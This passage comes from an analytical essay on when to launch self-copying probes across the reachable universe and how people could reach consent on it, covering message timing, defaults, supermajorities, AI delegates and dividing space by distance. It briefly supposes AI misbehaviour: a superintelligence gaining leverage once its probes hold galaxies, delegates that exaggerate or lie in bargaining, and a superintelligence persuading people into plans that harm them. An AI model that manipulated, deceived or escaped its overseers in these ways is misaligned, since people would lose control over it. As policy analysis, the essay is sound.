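| Braking rocket | Launch speed | Galaxies within range | Time needed with the whole swarm |
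|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% of light speed | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% of light speed | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% of light speed | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

These times allow for spare probes, because dust would destroy some on the way. Each galaxy gets two probes at the lower speeds and forty at the highest. The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's partly because these probes coast, so the expansion of space slows them down.

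The result depends heavily on the machine weighing 30 grams. If it weighed 500 tons, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as the upper limit, the launch would take between 750 and 11,400 years. Even a delay of 11,400 years would lose only about two parts in a million of the reachable universe. Their weakest assumptions are about the rockets' efficiency and the dust. If there were ten times as much large dust, probes would struggle to get beyond the Local Group.

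People who want to keep Mercury could ask for a slower launch. Spreading the six-hour launch over ten years would take only 0.007% of the Sun's output, which a far smaller swarm could collect.

### How long can the probes wait for orders?

A message travels faster than the probes but sets out later, and the expansion of space limits how far it can go. By Ord's figures, a message sent T years from now falls about T light years short of the 16.5 billion that light leaving today can cover. A probe that leaves today and keeps up a fraction f of the speed of light can cover f times 16.5 billion. A message can therefore still reach every galaxy the probes hold as long as

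T < (1 − f) × 16.5 billion years

The last two rows of the table allow for the fact that the shrinkage slows down over billions of years.

| Probe speed | Share of the reachable universe within range | Longest wait before some probes can no longer get the message |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9999% of light speed | 99.9997% | 16,500 years |
| 99% of light speed | 97% | 165 million years |
| 80% of light speed | 51% | 3.8 billion years |
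| 50% of light speed | 12.5% | 12 billion years |

If probes travelled at exactly the speed of light, every galaxy that Earth would lose by launching late would also be too far away to receive a late message. Probes launched early would still reach these galaxies, but they would have to follow instructions fixed at launch or decide for themselves. If discussion on Earth lasted a billion years, this would apply to 2.9 billion galaxies.

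If the discussion took a century, the message would overtake a probe travelling at 99% of light speed after 10,000 years, 9,900 light years from Earth. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away, so people could talk for 25,000 years and still get their decision to the probes before any arrived there.

But Earth would never receive most of the replies. Ord calculates that a traveller who goes further than 8.2 billion light years can neither return nor send back a signal. Only around 2 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies lie within that distance. Nobody on Earth would ever find out whether the probes in the other galaxies had obeyed.

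The most distant probes could carry copies of some voters' minds. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that one gram of diamond could store the brains of everyone in Britain, assuming that computers can run human minds. At that density, all 8.2 billion people would fit into about 130 grams. People who had agreed to be copied could continue the discussion on arrival, although copies in different galaxies might well reach different answers.

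### What would early probes save?

If people decide within a century, launching probes early saves only about 300 galaxies. By the break-even rule, launching early is a mistake if it adds even a one-in-55-million chance of ruining the whole future, and a hurried launch could easily add more.

The case for sending probes early is stronger if humanity could lose territory to rivals as well as to the expansion of space. If a rival civilisation were only 6 million years away, waiting 100,000 years would lose humanity about 2.5% of what it could otherwise have held, and early probes would prevent this. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever arrives first could keep them indefinitely.

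Armstrong and Sandberg expect other civilisations to see this too. Each might claim galaxies it had no use for, just to stop others from using them against it. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine "police probes" that sit quietly in a galaxy and prevent unauthorised changes, but such precautions would look like attacks to other civilisations.

Early probes would also insure against a catastrophe on Earth. In the earlier example, deliberation gradually improved a plan that started out half as good as it could be. With a 0.01% chance of catastrophe each year, the best wait before launch was 1,700 years, and the expected result was 77% of cosmic value. If the probes have already left and will carry out the half-good plan unless they receive a message, it is best to deliberate for about 2,400 years, and the expected result rises to 86%. With a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, sending probes early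 raises the expected result from 50%, achieved by launching at once with the half-good plan, to 62.5%, achieved by deliberating for about 700 years after the probes leave.

This works only if the probes are eventually allowed to act without an answer. If they must do nothing until people consent, a catastrophe on Earth that prevented a reply would leave them idle for ever.

### Launching needs consent too

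Ada thinks people should stay out of other galaxies, so she would hardly be reassured to learn that the probes were only holding those galaxies. Sending billions of self-copying machines into space is itself a large step, and people may want a say in it before they discuss anything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement that nobody should send settling probes beyond the Solar System, "at least temporarily, or without widespread approval". The agreement is meant to give people time to think, with a superintelligence's help, before space settlement begins.

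A radio message can still call off early probes that obey it, but there may be no way to stop any that don't. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a group leaving fast enough could never be caught.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes that every probe carry an AI that enforces a short list of rules wherever it lands. This "nightwatchman" would stop settlers from seizing other people's resources, creating enormous suffering or doing anything that might destroy the universe. The article warns against sending the probes first and the nightwatchmen later, because rogue settlers might outrun or overpower them. People could vote to update the rules, but only until the most distant settlements had drifted out of range.

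The nightwatchmen could also go wrong. If they all had the same design, one flaw could affect every settlement, but using many designs would make it more likely that at least one was faulty. Forethought therefore accepts that the probes may have to wait while people think about the rules.

Early launch still requires agreement, but it may make agreement easier to reach. "Hold this galaxy and wait" is a much shorter instruction than a plan for using the galaxy, and people who disagree about the plan might all accept the instruction.

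But people should also consider that launching the probes would weaken their bargaining position. Before the launch, a superintelligence that respects their refusal has no galaxies, but afterwards it holds billions, and people have to trust it to give them up. A faction that took control of the transmitter on Earth could also give orders to every probe within range.

### Rules that limit the delay

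If the probes stay at home, the procedure for getting consent has to finish in reasonable time. Several rules could help, but each gives less protection than a unanimity rule would.

| Rule | Cause of delay it removes | Protection it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline with a default | Talks that never end | The power to prevent the default by refusing |
| A supermajority | Individual holdouts | The veto of anyone in a small minority |
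| Compensation | Refusals by people who expect to lose | Part or all of the right to keep what nothing can replace |
| Representatives or AI delegates | The time it takes to consult billions of people | Each person's own decision |
| Reversible steps first | Harmless work held up by a dispute over the whole plan | The bargaining power of refusing everything at once |
| Dividing the cosmos by distance | Disputes between people who care about different places | A say over distant galaxies |

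Of these, only the deadline guarantees an end. A supermajority may never form, and delegates can argue for ever.

### Who gains by stalling?

A deadline for agreement can be generous, since waiting even a thousand years loses very little of the future's value. It is harder to choose the default, which is what happens if there is no agreement by then.

Suppose a superintelligence wants as many galaxies as it can get, and the deadline is a thousand years away. About 3,000 galaxies will go out of reach before then.

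- If the default gives it everything, it has no reason to offer people more than about 3,000 galaxies for an immediate deal. It can simply let the time run out.
- If the default is an equal split, it will not accept much less than half.
- If the default is that nobody ever launches anything, it should accept almost any share. People who are happy on Earth can stall at no cost to themselves.

When both sides are patient, then, the choice of default nearly determines the deal. This makes it important to choose the default early, before anyone knows who will benefit. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the United States and China, which might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. They could agree to share while the race to superintelligence was still open, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to agree.

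On LessWrong, Thomas Cederborg criticises a version of coherent extrapolated volition in which delegates representing each person's idealised wishes bargain over what the machine should do. Cederborg objects that people who want to harm others gain bargaining power from that wish.

For example, suppose there are a thousand delegates, and if they fail to agree, the machine picks one at random and does whatever that delegate wants. One of them wants everyone else to be tormented, which the others consider 10,000 times as bad as the best future would be good. For them, a one-in-a-thousand chance of this outweighs anything they could expect to gain from the draw. Even a deal that gave them nothing would be better than no deal, so the cruel delegate can demand almost the whole reachable universe in return for leaving them alone. A merely selfish delegate couldn't make the same demand, because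 if he won the draw, the others would be no worse off than if they had accepted.

If the default is that nobody launches anything, this threat disappears. Cruel people could still refuse to agree, but they couldn't threaten anyone with something worse than the present. An equal split is less safe, because a cruel party could fill its own galaxies with victims. An equal split would therefore need a rule against that, such as the one the nightwatchmen would enforce.

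### How strong is "strong public buy-in"?

Some campaigners already want a consent requirement for building superintelligence. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in late 2025 by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, calls for a ban that would be lifted only with scientific agreement on safety and "strong public buy-in". It has more than 71,000 signatures. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists early supporters as different as Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

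The statement sets no threshold for "strong" and no date by which anyone must measure it. It also doesn't say which public has to agree, or how, so a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament could each qualify, in one country or in every country.

The campaign to prohibit superintelligence uses polls as evidence. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, announces the initiative for the institute and cites a new poll as showing that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public buy-in. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that the institute's polling found 64% agreement with its position and 5% support for the status quo. If 64% counts as strong support for a ban, it should perhaps also count as strong support for lifting one, though someone who wanted a two-thirds majority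 could say that neither was strong enough.

This vagueness is acceptable in a short public appeal, and may have helped such different people to sign it, but it would be a serious fault in a law. Because the ban is the default, its supporters would never have to agree that support for lifting it was strong enough. They could reject 70% support this year and 80% in twenty years' time. That default is sensible if they are right about the danger, but it could let the ban continue indefinitely even after scientists had agreed that superintelligence was safe.

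A supermajority rule would at least set a definite threshold for consent. If the launch needed 90% support, up to 820 million people could refuse without stopping it. That is far more than needed to deal with strategic holdouts, since in the model of sticky demands, requiring consent from all but one person was enough to remove them. But if support stayed at 85%, the launch would never happen.

One solution is a threshold that falls over time. The launch might need 99% support in the first century, 90% in the second and a simple majority after a thousand years. Small minorities would have a veto early on, when there was most left to discuss, but they would know it was going to expire. However, a 60% majority could refuse to compromise and wait for the threshold to fall. To protect the other 40%, the vote would have to exclude some things, such as taking Bram's farm.

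### Can AI shorten the discussion?

Much of the delay may come from the time people need to work out what they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could soon produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that AI's research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that human decisions would speed up enough to keep pace with technological change. They imagine the last hundred years of that change happening to people who were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also imagine history running at ten times its real speed, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been much riskier. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate,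 and MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect superintelligence to shorten this dramatically in every case.

AI delegates could avoid some of these limits by negotiating on people's behalf. Eight billion of them could exchange offers in the time it takes one person to read a page. They could also be more open than human negotiators, who often hide what they would accept in case the talks fail and the other side uses it against them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI delegates could tell each other everything, report only the final deal and forget the rest.

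Forgetting protects people if the talks fail, but if they succeed, the deal can still reflect what the delegates revealed. If Bram's delegate admits that he would move for a slightly larger farm, that may be all he gets. He would do better with a delegate that exaggerated what he needed. To prevent this, everyone would have to use delegates that couldn't lie, and people who expected honesty to hurt them might refuse.

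It also matters whether a delegate's signature is final. If people still have to approve the deal, they need time to understand it, and some will say no. If the signature is final, a delegate that misjudges its client gives away something the client never agreed to give up. Elected representatives present the same choice, and voters can replace them at the next election, but replacing a delegate after a launch would not help.

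AI could also change what people want. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, an older language model, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. A superintelligence could use the same ability to correct Bram's mistakes about its plan, or to talk him into a plan that was bad for him. If it can persuade anyone of anything, people's agreement is only weak evidence that a plan is good for them. People who suspect this may stop listening, even when its arguments are good.

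A superintelligence that is already safe has little reason to take these risks for speed. Letting people take a century instead of a decade loses about 270 more galaxies. AI can do the research quickly and then leave people to decide at their own pace. Speed is worth more when there is a high chance of catastrophe, or when people are dying because medicine that could save them has to wait for the same decision.

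### Paying people, and starting with what they can undo

Some people would refuse only because the launch would leave them worse off, and compensating them would remove that reason. The superintelligence could instead be allowed to go ahead once it had paid, even if the person didn't agree. Lawyers call this a liability rule, under which others may take what is yours as long as they pay its value. This rule prevents any owner from causing a long delay, but Bram loses his right to say no, and somebody else decides what his farm is worth. If compensation stays voluntary, he keeps that right, but the superintelligence may never get the farm.

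Another way to save time is to ask first about steps that people could reverse. The superintelligence might first propose work on medicine, then a mine on an asteroid, then telescopes far from the Sun. It could begin each step as soon as people had approved it, without waiting for them to decide the future of 20 billion galaxies. They would also see whether it kept its promises before they agreed to anything permanent.

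The important threshold is probably the launch of the first fast probe that can copy itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that the first claims to star systems could become permanent after that. Forethought thinks that slow probes and probes that cannot copy themselves pose little threat.

However, a long series of reversible steps can have an irreversible result. Each new mine makes the next one seem less important, and by the time the superintelligence asks for consent to launch the probes, the launchers may be ready and millions of people may depend on the industry that built them. Refusing then would be much harder than refusing at the start. A regular vote on whether to dismantle everything would give people some protection, if they were willing to go through with it.

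### Dividing the cosmos by distance

Most people care far more about what happens near Earth than about a galaxy they could never visit. Someone who wants to create as much happiness as possible cares more about distant space, because nearly all the resources are there. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes giving each side what it cares about most by dividing space into shells around the Earth, with ordinary human life in the innermost ones and stranger projects further out.

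It illustrates the gains with a simple bargain. Let x be the share of nearby resources that goes to the strange projects, and y their share of distant resources. The two sides value the result as follows:

ordinary side: 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

strange side: x + 100y

If the two sides split everything equally, each gets 50.5. If the ordinary side takes everything nearby and the strange side takes everything distant, each gets 100. An equal split is therefore a useful default here, because neither side gains by stalling and both can do almost twice as well by agreeing.

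William MacAskill gives a similar example, in which one group uses the Milky Way for an ideal version of ordinary life and another fills all the other reachable galaxies with as much wellbeing as possible. Both groups could think the result nearly perfect. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that humans could keep the Solar System and a large share of other resources, and let morally reflective AIs decide what to do with the rest.

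The human share could be much bigger than one galaxy. A sphere with a radius of a billion light years contains about four million galaxies but only 0.02% of the reachable universe. Even if the people in it created nothing of cosmic value, setting it aside would lose as much value as waiting 1.2 million years.

Humans could own that much space but couldn't govern it from Earth. Forethought notes that historical empires held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive. Light takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star, so people in most of the human region would have to govern themselves.

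Dividing space by distance doesn't help when two groups want the same nearby place. *Stratified Utopia* mentions the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where some Jews want to rebuild the Temple and Muslims want to keep the Al-Aqsa Mosque. It also fails when people object to what others do with their own share. One reader imagined one person who sees wild nature as a hell of suffering and another who would find life in a world managed by AI a kind of torture. The essay's author replied that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about the total amount, so distant galaxies would matter more to them. That may be true of most of them, but they might still refuse to leave nearby animals to suffer.

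Other people would object to the distant projects. Bentham's Bulldog admits that many might be horrified if the best use of a galaxy turned out to be creating vast numbers of lives barely worth living. Ada would object to any use at all. The division gives her a generous share she never wanted and takes away her say over whether the rest is used.

*Stratified Utopia* puts the chance of such a future at only about 5%. The estimate multiplies four guesses, one of which is a 45% chance that ordinary values will stay focused on nearby space. If people lived for millions of years, they might come to want distant galaxies for themselves, and a division they had once accepted could then seem unfair.

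The essay also proposes firewalls that would stop people in the inner shells from finding out about the outer ones, so that they could live ordinary lives undisturbed. If the superintelligence put up the firewalls before asking for consent, people would be agreeing to something they weren't allowed to know about. If it asked first, their descendants could neither examine nor reopen the decision.
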